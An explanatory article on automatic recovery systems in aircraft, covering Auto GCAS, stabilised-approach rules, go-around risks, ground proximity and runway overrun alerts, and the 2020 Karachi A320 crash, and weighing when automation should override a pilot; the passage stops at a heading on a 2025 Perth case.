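# Automatic recovery systems in aircraft: when an autopilot should take control from the pilot

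## What does it mean for an aircraft to take control from its pilot?

An automatic recovery is a manoeuvre that an aircraft starts and flies to escape imminent danger, without a pilot's command. Fighters in service have used them since 2014. Some light aircraft can land themselves in an emergency, and airliners have milder protections, including warnings, automatic thrust, and limits on how far a pilot can pitch or bank.

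In May 2016, an F-16's ground collision system, Auto GCAS, took control from an unconscious student pilot. The student, from the Arizona Air National Guard, had passed out during a turn of more than 8 g (eight times the force of gravity), and the jet dived out of control from 17,000 feet, the height given in the U.S. Air Force's *Point of recovery*. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes how the instructor, watching from another cockpit, repeatedly radioed "Two recover" but could do nothing else. Auto GCAS began its recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, according to the timeline in Jalopnik's *Watch An F-16 Save The Life Of Its Unconscious Pilot*. It rolled the jet upright and pulled into a 5 g climb, and the dive bottomed out at 4,370 feet. The student came round during the pull and added to it, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The system then returned control to the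 student.

Hardly anyone would object to that intervention, because the pilot was unconscious and the ground was seconds away. It is much harder to decide whether an aircraft should overrule an airline captain who passes 500 feet on approach to a runway fifteen knots too fast. This captain is awake and has broken a company rule, but will very probably land without incident and may have a good reason for continuing. The answer depends on some details of how a landing normally goes.

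### A normal approach

A jet descends to the runway at an angle of about 3 degrees, losing a little over 300 feet per nautical mile. In the typical profile in the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Airplane Flying Handbook*, the final descent starts about 5 miles out. The crew has the wheels down and the landing flaps set by 1,000 feet above the ground. By 500 feet, they have brought the engines up from idle to the thrust that holds the speed steady.

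The reference speed for landing, VREF, is 1.3 times the stall speed. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack). Flying too slowly leads to a stall. The descent rate depends on the ground speed and the angle of the descent path. For a 3-degree path, pilots estimate it by halving the ground speed in knots and multiplying by ten, so 130 knots gives 650 feet per minute. Trigonometry gives about 690, but the rule is easier to use in a cockpit.

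The aircraft should cross the start of the runway (the threshold) at about 50 feet. When the wheels are about 15 feet above the runway, the pilot raises the nose by 1 to 3 degrees to slow the descent (the flare), closes the throttles, and touches down about 1,000 feet along the runway.

An approach is stabilised if, by a defined height that pilots call the gate, the aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed, thrust and descent rate, and set up for landing. FAA safety guidance sets the gate at 1,000 feet when the crew is flying on instruments and 500 feet in visual conditions. An approach that fails any of these criteria at or below the gate is unstable, and the standard response is to go around.

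Jets need this discipline more than propeller aircraft do. A propeller blows air over the wing, so adding power increases lift at once. A jet pilot who gets low and slow must wait for the engines to speed up and then for the aircraft to accelerate. Meanwhile, the extra drag of slow flight makes the aircraft sink faster.

### Why a go-around starts with a descent

In a go-around, the pilot abandons the landing, adds thrust and climbs away. On a Boeing 777, the pilot pushes the takeoff/go-around switch, sets the flaps to 20 degrees, applies go-around thrust and raises the nose smoothly to 15 degrees. *Piloted Simulation Evaluation of a Model-Predictive Automatic Recovery System*, from a NASA project by Litt, Liu and colleagues, takes these steps from a 777 training manual. The Flight Safety Foundation (2000) advises pilots to raise the nose, add thrust and select the go-around mode at the same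 time to keep the height loss small. The change in thrust upsets the pitch balance while the pilot is trying to set the pitch.

None of this produces an immediate climb. An airliner descending at 650 feet per minute drops about 11 feet every second, and it keeps dropping until extra lift stops the descent. Raising the nose provides some of that lift straight away but slows the aircraft. The rest comes only as the engines build thrust, and US rules allow a jet engine up to five seconds to go from 15 to 95 per cent of takeoff power. A 777 that begins an automatic go-around at 50 feet loses about 30 feet before it starts to climb.

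Recovery is harder when the aircraft starts out slow with its engines near idle. Litt and colleagues wrote soon after Asiana Flight 214 struck the seawall at San Francisco in July 2013. Its throttles began to move forward eight seconds before impact, when the aircraft was at 125 feet and flying at 112 knots, well below its reference speed of 137 knots. Five seconds later, the engines had reached only about half power.

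A go-around can also be dangerous. SKYbrary's *Go-around from Low Airspeed/Low Thrust* (2025) describes a Thomsonfly Boeing 737 whose crew did not notice their speed decaying on a night approach near Bournemouth in 2007. They went around, mishandled the pitch, and stalled the aircraft with its nose far too high before recovering. A system that starts go-arounds on its own therefore has to start them early enough and fly them well.

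### Autopilots, modes and protections

Three devices do most of an airliner's automatic flying. The autopilot moves the control surfaces, and the autothrottle, or autothrust, sets engine power. The flight director draws a cue on the pilot's display that shows where to point the nose, but it doesn't move any controls. In an example from SKYbrary's *Autopilot Flight Director System (AFDS)*, when a pilot selects a higher altitude, the cue moves up, the autopilot (if engaged) follows it, and the autothrottle adds power for the climb.

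An autopilot does not take control from the pilot, who engages it and can disengage it instantly. US rules require a quick-disengage control on both control wheels (eCFR, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*). The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) states that the pilot flying "is always controlling the airplane", whether the autopilot is on or off. Under that doctrine, an autopilot is a tool. An automatic recovery fits the doctrine badly because the pilot did not ask for it and its commands replace the pilot's while it lasts.

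An autopilot mode is a task, usually one the pilot has selected, such as holding an altitude, flying a heading or following an approach path. A protection is a limit that applies whatever the task. The two can conflict, for example when the autopilot is following the approach path with too little thrust and the speed decays to the low-speed limit. The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), a circular for manufacturers, describes three designs for this situation. The autopilot may leave the path to hold the minimum speed, stay in approach mode and sound an alert, or sound an alert and disconnect. The FAA expects the pilot to add thrust with all three, but two airliners can respond differently to the same mistake, so pilots have to know how the aircraft they are flying will respond.

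### From a warning to a takeover

Interventions come in four strengths: warn, guide, limit, take over.

A pilot who receives a warning must still understand it, choose a response and fly it, which takes seconds and requires the pilot to be conscious. This applies even to time-critical warnings, the most urgent class in the FAA's *AC 25.1322-1* (2010), which cover dangers such as terrain, windshear (an abrupt change of wind) and low energy.

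With guidance, the pilot still flies the aircraft but doesn't choose the maneuver. In windshear, for example, some flight directors show the pitch to fly, and the pilot follows the cue by hand. The FAA's circular for manufacturers advises that the autopilot should normally disconnect at that point, unless the manufacturer has shown that the autopilot can fly the escape maneuver safely.

At the third level, the system acts on the pilot's own inputs. The pilot still chooses the manoeuvre, but envelope protection resists or prevents flight outside safe limits of speed, bank, pitch or angle of attack. If the pilot pulls back too hard, the controls may push back, or the system may limit the nose-up response to what the wing can withstand. Litt and colleagues describe the 777's protections as a deterrent that the pilot can override.

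In a takeover the computer picks it, as in the F-16.

These levels apply to individual controls more than to whole aircraft. For example, the 777's autothrottle has a "wake up" function that takes over only the engines, adding thrust as the speed nears the stall while the pilot still controls pitch. Engineers use "authority" for how much control a system may exercise and for how long, and "override" for the pilot's means of stopping or overpowering it. You need to know both to understand what "takes control" means for a particular system.

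### A broken rule or a coming crash

An automatic recovery system can react when the pilot departs from procedure or when the aircraft is about to be lost. Most disagreements about these systems stem from the choice between the two.

A procedural trigger compares the flight with a written standard: fifteen knots fast at the 500-foot gate, so go around. A physical trigger depends on a calculation that the aircraft is about to run out of room to escape. The NASA prototype works this way. Once a second it predicts how much height a go-around started now would cost. If *h* is the present height and Δ*h* the predicted loss, the computer takes over when

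*h* − Δ*h* < 50 feet,

unless the aircraft is already close to the runway, where the floor drops to zero. The design does not require a stabilised approach. A pilot can break every criterion at the gate and keep control so long as an escape remains.

Suppose an aircraft is sinking at 650 feet per minute towards a point short of the runway and would lose 30 feet in a go-around. A trigger at the 500-foot gate acts as soon as the aircraft reaches that height. The physical trigger acts 39 seconds later, at 80 feet, when the aircraft is about seven seconds from the ground. By then almost nobody would dispute that it must climb, but there is very little margin for a slow engine or a poor prediction.

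Whether an aircraft should take control at the gate is open to dispute. In *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026), the UK regulator, the CAA, accepts that many unstable approaches end in an uneventful landing, but reports that continuing one makes an adverse event 80 to 100 times more likely. Both can be true because the starting risk is so small. The CAA also allows the aircraft's commander to continue when a specific hazard, such as a fault in the aircraft, makes a go-around more dangerous than landing. A computer that only checks airspeed against a limit cannot take that hazard into account.

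Procedural limits are also partly conventions. The FAA's handbook limits speed to 10 knots above target by 500 feet, while SKYbrary's *Stabilised Approach* allows up to 20 knots above VREF. Some airlines use a single gate and others add a lower one for clear weather, although the CAA points out that weather does not directly change the aircraft's energy. An approach that is stable at the gate can still become unstable at 300 feet.

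Each physical trigger covers only the danger that its designers chose to calculate. The CAA finds that the adverse events after a continued unstable approach are most often hard landings, deep landings (touching down too far along the runway) and tail strikes. According to the FAA, a prolonged flare uses about 250 feet of runway for each excess knot, so an aircraft that arrives 20 knots fast could float for an extra 5,000 feet and land deep. The NASA system would not react, because the aircraft is over the runway and in no danger of hitting the ground short of it. A speed check at the gate would have caught the problem with most of a minute left to deal with it.

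### Three ways to get it wrong

The FAA calls a cockpit alert false if it results from a failure of the alerting system or its sensor, and a nuisance if the system is working as designed but the alert is unnecessary. Automatic interventions can go wrong in the same two ways, and a system can also fail to intervene when it should.

A nuisance activation is an intervention by a correctly working system when the pilot would have recovered safely. The NASA prototype occasionally activated on what looked like an acceptable path to the runway, because its 50-foot floor ended in an abrupt step about 1,000 feet before the threshold. Nuisance activations are hard to count outside a simulator because, once the system has intervened, nobody can observe what the pilot would have done.

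False activations come from bad data, faults or logic errors. Suppose the height signal in that same system stuck at 60 feet while the aircraft was flying a good approach at 400 feet. The prediction would follow correctly from the input, but the go-around would be unnecessary. The FAA asks manufacturers to consider failures such as an autopilot engaging without a command and unintended thrust changes.

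A missed activation occurs when a system fails to intervene, or intervenes too late, when the aircraft needs it. In one NASA simulator run, the aircraft was already dangerously slow when the pilot suddenly pushed the nose down. The system's prediction, updated once a second, could not keep up, so the go-around began late and the aircraft came close to the ground before it climbed. A miss can also be part of the design. For example, the 777's autothrottle wake-up is not available in every autoflight mode.

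Setting a trigger to act earlier reduces misses but increases nuisance activations, and setting it later does the opposite. Timing has little effect on false activations, because a broken sensor can set off an early trigger or a late one. Preventing them takes better sensors and cross-checks. Designers can sometimes reduce either misses or nuisance activations without increasing the other. Litt and colleagues proposed running the prediction more often to reduce late triggers, and replacing the step in the floor with a ramp to reduce needless ones.

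## How often do pilots continue an unsafe approach, and how dangerous is it?

Most airlines require crews to go around whenever an approach is unstable at the gate, the height by which the aircraft must be stable. Crews do so in only about 3 in 100 unstable approaches and land in the rest. A system that enforced the rule would overrule many pilots who would have landed without damage. Whether it should depends on how dangerous those landings are and how dangerous the extra go-arounds would be.

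Most arguments about continued unsafe approaches start from *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study published by the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation. The study drew on worldwide online surveys of 2,340 pilots and 128 airline managers, and on a review of 64 go-arounds from accident and incident reports. The surveys asked people about their own decisions and beliefs, so they are better evidence of motives than of rates. The reviewers did not pick the go-arounds at random, so the sample can show how go-arounds go wrong but not how often.

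### Counting unstable approaches

Blajev and Curtis estimate that 3.5 to 4 per cent of all approaches are unstable. Curtis's slides about the project, *Go Around Decision Making*, list some of the underlying counts. An Airbus study found that 4 per cent of approaches were unstable and 3 per cent of those ended in a go-around. In a programme that puts observers in cockpits, the corresponding figures were 3.4 and 4 per cent.

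The most detailed later count of US flights, covering 2015 to 2018, is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around (ALG) Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team (JSAIT)* (2022). The team, a partnership of government and industry, found that 3 per cent of approaches were unstable. Pilots went around in 3 per cent of those, and in only 16 per cent of the egregiously unstable ones. AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), a commentary by an airline-safety columnist, still quotes 3 to 5 per cent.

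These numbers depend on what counts as unstable. FlightGlobal reported a much lower rate of 10 to 15 unstable approaches per 1,000 flights in 2018 and 2019, based on flight data from IATA, the airlines' trade association. The rate rose to 28 in April 2020 and 37 in May, when the pandemic had grounded most traffic. According to Blajev and Curtis, the FAA's data-sharing programme counts an approach as unstable only if it exceeds more than two limits, while most airlines require a go-around if it exceeds one. Therefore, probably more than 3 per cent of approaches break the written rule.

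At the 3 per cent rate, about 300 of every 10,000 approaches are unstable, and 9 of those crews go around while 291 land. Blajev and Curtis found one go-around for every 340 approaches in data from almost 500,000 flights, so 10,000 approaches should include about 29 go-arounds. Most of these have other causes, such as an aircraft still on the runway. If every crew obeyed the rule, the total would rise to about 320. A short-haul pilot, who now flies one or two go-arounds a year, would fly ten or twenty.

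Some airlines may already be close to full compliance. A couple told the Foundation's researchers, off the record, that their crews went around from nearly every unstable approach. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team also found wide variation between US carriers and could not explain it.

In Britain, by contrast, the CAA issued Safety Notice SN-2026/008 in August 2026 because crews were continuing more unstable approaches to a landing. It based the notice on mandatory occurrence reports and airlines' own safety data but published no figures for the increase, so its size is hard to judge, as is how much of it comes from better reporting.

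### How many accidents would a go-around prevent?

Blajev and Curtis argue that the decision to go around could prevent more accidents than any other single decision. They report in their summary that a go-around could have avoided 83 per cent of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of a runway. They equate this to 54 per cent of all accidents.

The 54 per cent figure does not follow from the 83 per cent figure. Excursions made up 33 per cent of accidents, and 83 per cent of 33 is about 27. To get 54, you have to multiply 83 per cent by 65 per cent, the share of all accidents that happen during approach and landing. That group also includes hard landings, tail strikes and crashes short of the runway.

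The error seems to be in the wording of the 2017 summary, which applies the 83 per cent to excursions. At least one later FAA and NASA paper repeats the mistake. Curtis's slides take the figure from a 2011 conference talk and give it as a share of all approach and landing accidents, which makes the multiplication correct. *Study*, a news item Trautvetter wrote during the research, quotes a Foundation official who explains the 54 per cent in the same way, using accidents from 2011.

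Even when worded correctly, the 54 per cent figure is an upper limit. Analysts judged after each accident whether a go-around would have prevented it, and Blajev and Curtis concede that such studies are somewhat subjective. The figure also depends on the assumption that all those go-arounds would have ended safely.

A check at the gate could prevent far fewer excursions. In the Foundation's 16 years of data, 52 per cent of landing excursions followed a stable approach, and the trouble began only during the landing. About two-thirds of the aircraft that ran off the side had flown a stable approach, against 37 per cent of those that ran off the end. Boeing's study of overruns from 2003 to 2010 put the latter figure at 68 per cent, so the true share for overruns is uncertain. On either figure, a computer that decided only once, at 500 feet, whether to take control would miss a large share of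 excursions.

The CAA also cites an older Foundation finding that unstable approaches were a factor in 66 per cent of approach and landing accidents. Litt and colleagues, the NASA engineers behind the go-around prototype, instead describe 66 per cent as the combined figure for approaches that were high or fast and those that were low or slow. They report that *continuing* an unstable approach was a causal factor in 40 per cent. Both figures appear to come from a Foundation task force that analysed 76 accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997.

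The two descriptions are compatible, since an approach that is badly high, low, fast or slow is normally unstable by definition. But the 40 per cent figure is more relevant here because it is closer to measuring the decision to continue. Both figures are also old. CANSO's *Unstable Approaches*, guidance that the air traffic control industry's trade body wrote with airline, pilot and controller groups, gives 16 per cent for 2012 to 2016. The drop may be partly real progress and partly a result of different ways of classifying accidents, but either way 66 per cent is a poor guide to today's accidents.

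### A large multiple of a small number

According to the CAA, an adverse event is 80 to 100 times as likely as usual when a pilot continues an unstable approach. The CAA published no base rate, so the absolute risk cannot be calculated from this figure. If 1 stable approach in 100,000 ends in an adverse event, then at 90 times the risk, about 1 continued unstable approach in 1,100 does. If the base rate is 1 in 1,000, about 1 in 11 does. A pilot or an engineer would want to respond very differently to those two risks.

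Worldwide totals give a rough upper limit on the risk of an accident when crews land from an unstable approach. The Flight Safety Foundation (2026) reports that IATA counted 51 airline accidents in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights, which implies about 39 million flights. If 3 per cent of those had unstable approaches and nearly all continued, crews made about 1.1 million unstable landings. Even if all 51 accidents had involved such landings, the risk would be about 1 in 22,000. If unstable approaches contributed to only about a tenth of accidents, as CANSO's figures suggest, the risk would be nearer 1 in 220,000. Using IATA's lower count of unstable approaches would make both risks two or three times higher, because the same number of accidents would be spread over fewer landings.

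The hard landings, deep landings and tail strikes that dominate the CAA's comparison are mostly less serious than that, and can damage an aircraft badly without hurting anyone. Some count as accidents, and IATA (2026) lists tail strikes, landing gear events and runway excursions among the most common accidents of 2025. In *Unstabilised approaches* (2025), the Swiss regulator BAZL recorded no accidents or serious incidents from unstable approaches in 2024, although crews corrected a third of the deviations rather late.

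A go-around also would not remove all of the extra risk of an unstable approach. Gusty wind can both make an approach unstable and cause a hard landing, and a crew that goes around in gusts will usually meet them again on the second attempt.

### When the go-around is the dangerous part

The study found that one in ten go-around reports records a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. The 2017 summary applies that figure to all go-arounds, but pilots are presumably more likely to report a go-around that went badly, so the true share could be lower. The study's flight data give a firmer figure for one kind of error, flying too fast for the flap setting, which crews did in 2.4 per cent of go-arounds in single-aisle jets and 3.4 per cent in larger jets.

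The researchers reviewed 64 go-arounds and rated 18 as high risk, 25 as moderate risk and 21 as carrying no particular risk. Pilots' handling or management was responsible in 34 of the 43 risky cases, usually because they did not start the manoeuvre properly. Controllers were responsible in another eight, for instance by letting an aircraft take off into the path of one that was going around.

Late decisions and surprise were common in the high-risk go-arounds. Crews had delayed the decision in 39 per cent of them, against 8 per cent of the moderate ones. The high-risk go-arounds were also less likely to have followed an unstable approach. This mildly supports encouraging crews to go around more often at the gate, where they have height to spare and some warning that they may need to.

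Go-arounds that start high up carry their own risks. In AeroSafety World's *Go-Around Risks* (2015), the Boeing pilot Dave Carbaugh describes a Boeing 757 that went around at about 1,500 feet near Oslo, in poor visibility, with only 1,000 feet to climb before levelling off. The aircraft accelerated at first without climbing, then the automation added full thrust and it climbed rapidly to 2,500 feet. Its nose then dropped to 40 degrees below the horizon, and the crew pulled out of the dive at 3.6 g, 400 feet above the ground. Pilots often become disoriented in such cases. Strong acceleration feels like tilting backwards, so a pilot who cannot see the horizon may push the nose down, wrongly believing that the climb is too steep.

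Air traffic control can add to a crew's workload during a go-around. The CAA tells crews that busy airspace should not normally be a reason to continue an unstable approach, because controllers' procedures allow for a safe go-around. But the US Commercial Aviation Safety Team found that although crews carefully brief the published go-around route, controllers rarely, if ever, let them fly it. Controllers instead assign new headings and altitudes when crews are busiest.

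So a rule that multiplied go-arounds by eleven would remove some existing danger but create some new danger. Nobody can yet say how the two compare, because "potentially hazardous" and "adverse event" are different measures with no common scale.

### Why crews carry on

In 2019 a Cessna business jet carrying the retired racing driver Dale Earnhardt Jr. and his family bounced on landing in Tennessee, ran off the end of the runway and caught fire. All five people aboard survived. Aviation Week's *Checklist* quotes the US accident investigators' finding that the pilot continued an unstable approach "despite recognizing associated cues". The Foundation surveyed pilots to try to explain why they continue approaches they know are unstable.

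Each pilot in the survey recalled their most recent unstable approach or go-around. The researchers randomly assigned the many pilots who had experienced both to describe one or the other. Because the two groups contained similar people, this helps to separate the effects of the situation from those of the pilots' personalities. Hindsight could still bias the answers, since pilots have a reason to remember an approach as dangerous if they went around and as fine if they landed safely.

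The largest difference between pilots who recalled a go-around and pilots who recalled a landing was in how risky the approach had seemed. On a six-point scale of how risky or unmanageable the instability was, the go-around group gave it 4.2 and the landing group gave it 2.4. Some of this difference reflects real differences in conditions, since the pilots who landed were more likely to have had good visibility and about half as likely to have faced a wet or icy runway. Crews seem to assess the risk themselves and treat the company's limits as only one part of that assessment.

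Pilots learn little about this risk from experience. At the upper-limit accident risk of 1 in 22,000, a pilot who continued ten unstable approaches a year would expect one accident in more than 2,000 years. Each uneventful landing makes it seem more reasonable to continue the next unstable approach. The CAA calls the practice "insidious" for this reason, and Blajev and Curtis borrow the term "normalization of deviance" from studies of the space shuttle disasters.

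The other pilot's behaviour also matters. Of the pilots who went around, 56 per cent remembered someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13 per cent of those who landed. Pilots who landed were also more likely to report discomfort about challenging a colleague or speaking up to a dominant captain. Blajev and Curtis favour automated alerts partly because they do not depend on a junior pilot's willingness to object.

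It is less clear how much unease about the go-around itself influences pilots. The CAA names low confidence in flying the manoeuvre as an unacceptable reason to land, and wants airlines to train for go-arounds from awkward heights and speeds. Yet the surveyed pilots were very confident in their ability to fly one, scoring about 5.3 out of 6 whether they had landed or gone around. Those who landed reported slightly more reluctance to deal with a go-around's demands. They may have been avoiding the extra work and disruption more than the flying, although pilots may also overrate their skill at a manoeuvre they fly once or twice a year.

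Pilots who landed from an unstable approach tended to agree that they should not have made that decision, rating their agreement at 4.2 out of 6. Pilots who had gone around rated the same statement about their own decision at 1.4. Fewer than half of those who landed thought that their company reprimanded pilots for flying unstable approaches.

Managers often did not know that they had a problem. Only 32 per cent said they knew the industry's rate of compliance with the go-around rule, and those who gave a number guessed 20 per cent on average, about seven times the real figure. Many airlines' monitoring software flags an approach only when it breaks several limits, so a crew that breaks one may never be told. The analysis included only 128 managers' answers, but those who did not respond were probably no better informed.

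### Are the limits in the right place?

Pilots also complain that the criteria are unrealistic. Blajev and Curtis treat this as a major cause of non-compliance, but their data support this only modestly. In the randomly assigned groups, pilots who had landed agreed with their company's policy about as much as pilots who had gone around (4.2 and 4.3 out of 6). Disagreeing with the rules may make pilots respect them less in general without explaining why a crew breaks them on a particular day.

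*Exploring unstable approaches in aviation* (Kaya, Stallard and colleagues, 2025) examined 195 safety reports from one airline's Airbus flights into a single runway at London Gatwick. In 52 cases the crew broke the procedure by continuing to land or by going around too late. All 52 ended safely, and only two landings in all 195 reports were slightly firmer than usual. In 37 of the 52 cases, the aircraft missed the criteria at 1,000 feet but met them by 500 feet and landed. A computer enforcing the criteria at 1,000 feet would have made all 37 go around.

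This is weak evidence that breaking the rule is safe. With no accidents in 52 events, the true accident rate could still be as high as 5 or 6 per cent, far above any plausible estimate. The pilots also wrote the reports themselves, often with little detail. But the 37 recoveries do show that crews are sometimes already fixing an approach when it fails at 1,000 feet.

FAA and NASA researchers used simulators to test how late a crew can decide to go around. In the first phase, *Development of Possible Go-Around Criteria for Transport Aircraft*, airline crews had to land from a range of unstable starting points. The same deviation affected the touchdown about as much at 300 feet as at 500 feet, but landings were significantly worse when it occurred at 100 feet. The rate of descent at these heights, a standard item in airline criteria, made little or no difference because pilots corrected it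 quickly.

Campbell, Zaal and colleagues then tested a simpler rule in *Pilot Evaluation of Proposed Go-Around Criteria for Transport Category Aircraft*. Crews would check the approach at 1,000 and 500 feet and correct any problems, but they would have to go around only if the aircraft failed the criteria at 300 feet. To continue, it had to be between its target speed and 10 knots above it, close to both the approach path and the runway centreline, and free of terrain warnings. Twelve crews flew a Boeing 737 or an Airbus A330 simulator towards a short, wet runway with a tailwind, and the software pushed the aircraft off speed or off course below 500 feet.

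The landing data supported the 300-foot gate, and most pilots would have accepted the criteria with small changes. But many were uncomfortable with deciding so low, and some wanted an allowance for momentary deviations. Their acceptance of the rule depended heavily on their own tolerance for risk. A lower gate would avoid interrupting crews who are about to recover, but it leaves less time to act. At 650 feet per minute, an aircraft is 46 seconds from the ground at 500 feet and 28 seconds from it at 300.

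## What do airliners already warn about and correct by themselves?

Airliners warn pilots about terrain, traffic, low speed and, on the newest aircraft, a runway too short to stop on. A few functions also act on their own to limit what the controls can do, add thrust near the stall, steer clear of other aircraft, or descend when the cabin loses pressure. But no airliner in service appears to start a go-around or a terrain escape unless a pilot commands it.

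### From the ground below to the ground ahead

US airlines began fitting ground proximity warning systems (GPWS) in the mid-1970s. The early systems relied mainly on a radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the surface directly below and times the echo. This gives the height above that surface, up to about 2,500 feet. From the change in height, the computer works out how fast the aircraft and the ground are coming together:

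closure rate = descent rate + (ground speed × slope of the ground below)

The ground proximity warning system (GPWS) sounds an alert when an aircraft is closing on the ground too fast for its height. This can happen even in level flight if the ground is rising. At 240 knots, an aircraft covers about 405 feet every second, so over ground that rises 1 foot in every 10, it closes on the ground at about 40 feet per second, or 2,400 feet per minute. Other GPWS modes cover a steep descent, a loss of height after take-off, flight below the radio beam that marks the approach path (the glideslope), and flight close to the ground without the wheels or flaps set for landing.

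Because the altimeter points down, GPWS cannot detect a mountain ahead until the ground under the aircraft starts to rise. If that ground rises 1 foot for every 2 feet forward, the same aircraft, starting 2,000 feet above it, has only 10 seconds before impact. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, about 12 seconds after the first warning. The crew had pulled up but left the speed brakes out, and 159 people died.

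GPWS was also weak near airports. Every normal landing brings an aircraft close to the ground, so the designers made the system much less sensitive once the wheels and flaps were down. A crew that had lowered both and was descending steadily toward a point short of the runway might therefore get no warning.

The enhanced version, EGPWS, keeps the old modes and also uses the aircraft's position and a database of terrain and runways. The computer checks whether any terrain in the database falls inside a volume of airspace projected ahead along the flight path. Terrain in the outer part triggers a caution, typically about a minute before impact, and terrain in the inner part triggers a warning at about half a minute. The volume shrinks near a runway so that normal landings don't trigger alerts. A separate check compares the aircraft's height with its distance from the nearest runway, to catch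 an aircraft that is correctly configured for landing but descending in the wrong place. Both checks depend on an accurate position and a correct database.

The expected response depends on the alert. *Descent below minimum sector altitude, ground proximity alert and unstable approach* (2026), from Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, sets out the instructions for one Cessna 560 business jet. On hearing "caution, terrain", the pilot must immediately correct the flight path or the aircraft's configuration until the alert stops. On hearing "terrain, terrain, pull up", the pilot must disconnect the autopilot, apply maximum thrust, level the wings and raise the nose at 3 degrees per second to 20 degrees. Raising the nose that far from level takes nearly seven seconds.

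The ATSB credits EGPWS with helping to reduce controlled flight into terrain, but crashes of this type still made up 10 per cent of the world's fatal accidents in 2024. Satellite navigation and better approach procedures spread over the same decades, so EGPWS probably doesn't account for the whole reduction. The case that it helped is still convincing, because it covers the two situations in which the older system gave little or no warning.

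### Alerts for a bad approach and a short runway

Some airlines also fit alerts for unstable approaches. Honeywell's SmartLanding, an add-on to its EGPWS, compares speed, approach angle and flap setting with the airline's limits. Below about 1,000 feet it calls out the specific problem, such as "too fast" or "too high". If the problem remains at about 450 feet, the call becomes "unstable". This kind of procedural trigger could start an automatic go-around, but SmartLanding only gives a voice message.

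Overrun alerts address a different question, which is whether the aircraft can stop before the end of the runway. In its simplest form, the calculation adds the braking distance to the expected touchdown point:

stopping point = touchdown point + *v*² / 2*a*

Here *v* is the speed over the ground at touchdown and *a* is the deceleration. With a steady deceleration of 8 feet per second squared, an aircraft that lands at 137 knots needs about 3,300 feet to stop. At 157 knots it needs about 4,400 feet, a third more, and it will probably also touch down farther along the runway. The system repeats the calculation during the approach and again on the runway. An alert in the air gives the crew time to go around, and one on the ground prompts them to use full braking and reverse thrust.

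Unlike a single check at the gate, an overrun system can still react to a long float or weak braking after a stable approach.

EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Additional Airworthiness Specifications* (2026), a compilation of the EU regulator's rules, requires European airlines to have these alerts on every large commercial aeroplane that received its first individual airworthiness certificate on or after 1 July 2026. The system must handle at least dry and wet runways. Manufacturers can choose to add automatic braking to prevent or reduce an overrun. Airbus already offers a version that increases braking to maximum if the crew has armed the automatic brakes.

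The original European deadline was 1 January 2025. Regulators moved it because manufacturers were struggling to develop and certify the equipment, FlightGlobal reported. Britain's version, UK CAA's *26.205 Runway overrun awareness and alerting systems*, was due to start on 1 January 2026. UK CAA's *Delayed applicability of Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System (ROASS) requirement 26.205(a)* (2025) postponed that to 30 June, and the regulator then let the exemption expire. EASA approved Embraer's system for the E2 in July 2026, according to AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026).

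Neither rule covers aircraft already in service. Airliners often fly for 25 years, so many will lack overrun alerts for a long time unless their owners choose to add them. In *Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System (ROAAS)*, the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, calls for the alerts on all commercial transport aircraft. In the United States, an FAA advisory subgroup considered related alerts for aircraft lined up with the wrong surface or with a runway that is too short. Its members could not agree whether to require them on the existing fleet, although the US accident investigation agency supported a mandate.

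### Karachi, 2020: sixteen alerts before touchdown

On 22 May 2020 a Pakistan International Airlines Airbus A320, flight 8303, approached Karachi far too high. It was at about 9,000 feet some 15 miles from the runway, where it should have been at 3,000, according to AAIB Pakistan's official investigation report, *Accident of Pakistan International Airlines Flight PIA 8303 Airbus A320-214* (2023). The controller offered the crew a full turn to lose height, but they declined, saying they were comfortable. They then twice declined an instruction to turn left.

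The crew had lowered the wheels at about 7,200 feet. To reach the approach path from above, the autopilot pitched the nose down so steeply that it disconnected itself. Within seconds, the aircraft was descending at 7,400 feet per minute.

| Seconds before touchdown | Height | Alert | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 2,730 ft above sea level | Autopilot-off lights, with an overspeed chime at about the same time | Continued the approach |
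| 96 | 2,230 ft above sea level | "Sink rate" once and "pull up" twice | The first officer raised the nose and slowed the descent. The crew also retracted the wheels. |
| 40 | 750 ft above the ground | Red message and arrow: wheels not down | The captain said "Cancel it", and the crew silenced the chime |
| 33 to 12 | 500 to 24 ft above the ground | "Too low, terrain" ten times, "pull up" twice and "sink rate" once | Silenced the chime again at 365 ft and continued |

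The ground proximity system sounded sixteen alerts before touchdown, four of them "pull up". It stopped just below 30 feet, where it is designed to go silent. The aircraft landed on its engines, 4,500 feet along the runway. Fourteen seconds later the first officer called for a take-off, and the crew went around with two damaged engines, which both failed within minutes. The aircraft crashed into houses short of the runway, killing 97 of the 99 people aboard and one person on the ground.

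Some of the alerts were hard to interpret. The same repeating chime warned of both overspeed and wheels not down. It was already sounding for overspeed when the wheels warning began, so only the message and the arrow were new. When the crew silenced the chime, it started again three seconds later for the wheels. The overspeed chime also had priority over the sound that normally signals that the autopilot has disconnected, so the crew never heard that sound.

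The crew did not get a voice alert about the wheels either until the go-around had begun. When an aircraft is low with its wheels up, GPWS usually calls "too low, gear" at ordinary landing speeds and "too low, terrain" above about 190 knots. Flight 8303 was doing more than 200, which probably explains why the crew heard ten alerts about terrain with the runway in front of them.

But the crew could have known to go around without interpreting any of this. At 500 feet they were flying at 220 knots, 35 knots above the limit for their flap setting, and descending at 2,000 feet per minute. A minute before touchdown, the first officer had asked whether they should make the turn the controller had offered. The captain said no and took control. A better warning would still have depended on the captain to act, but a computer that enforced the gate would have started a go-around while both engines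 were working.

### Perth, 2025: eighteen seconds after "pull up"

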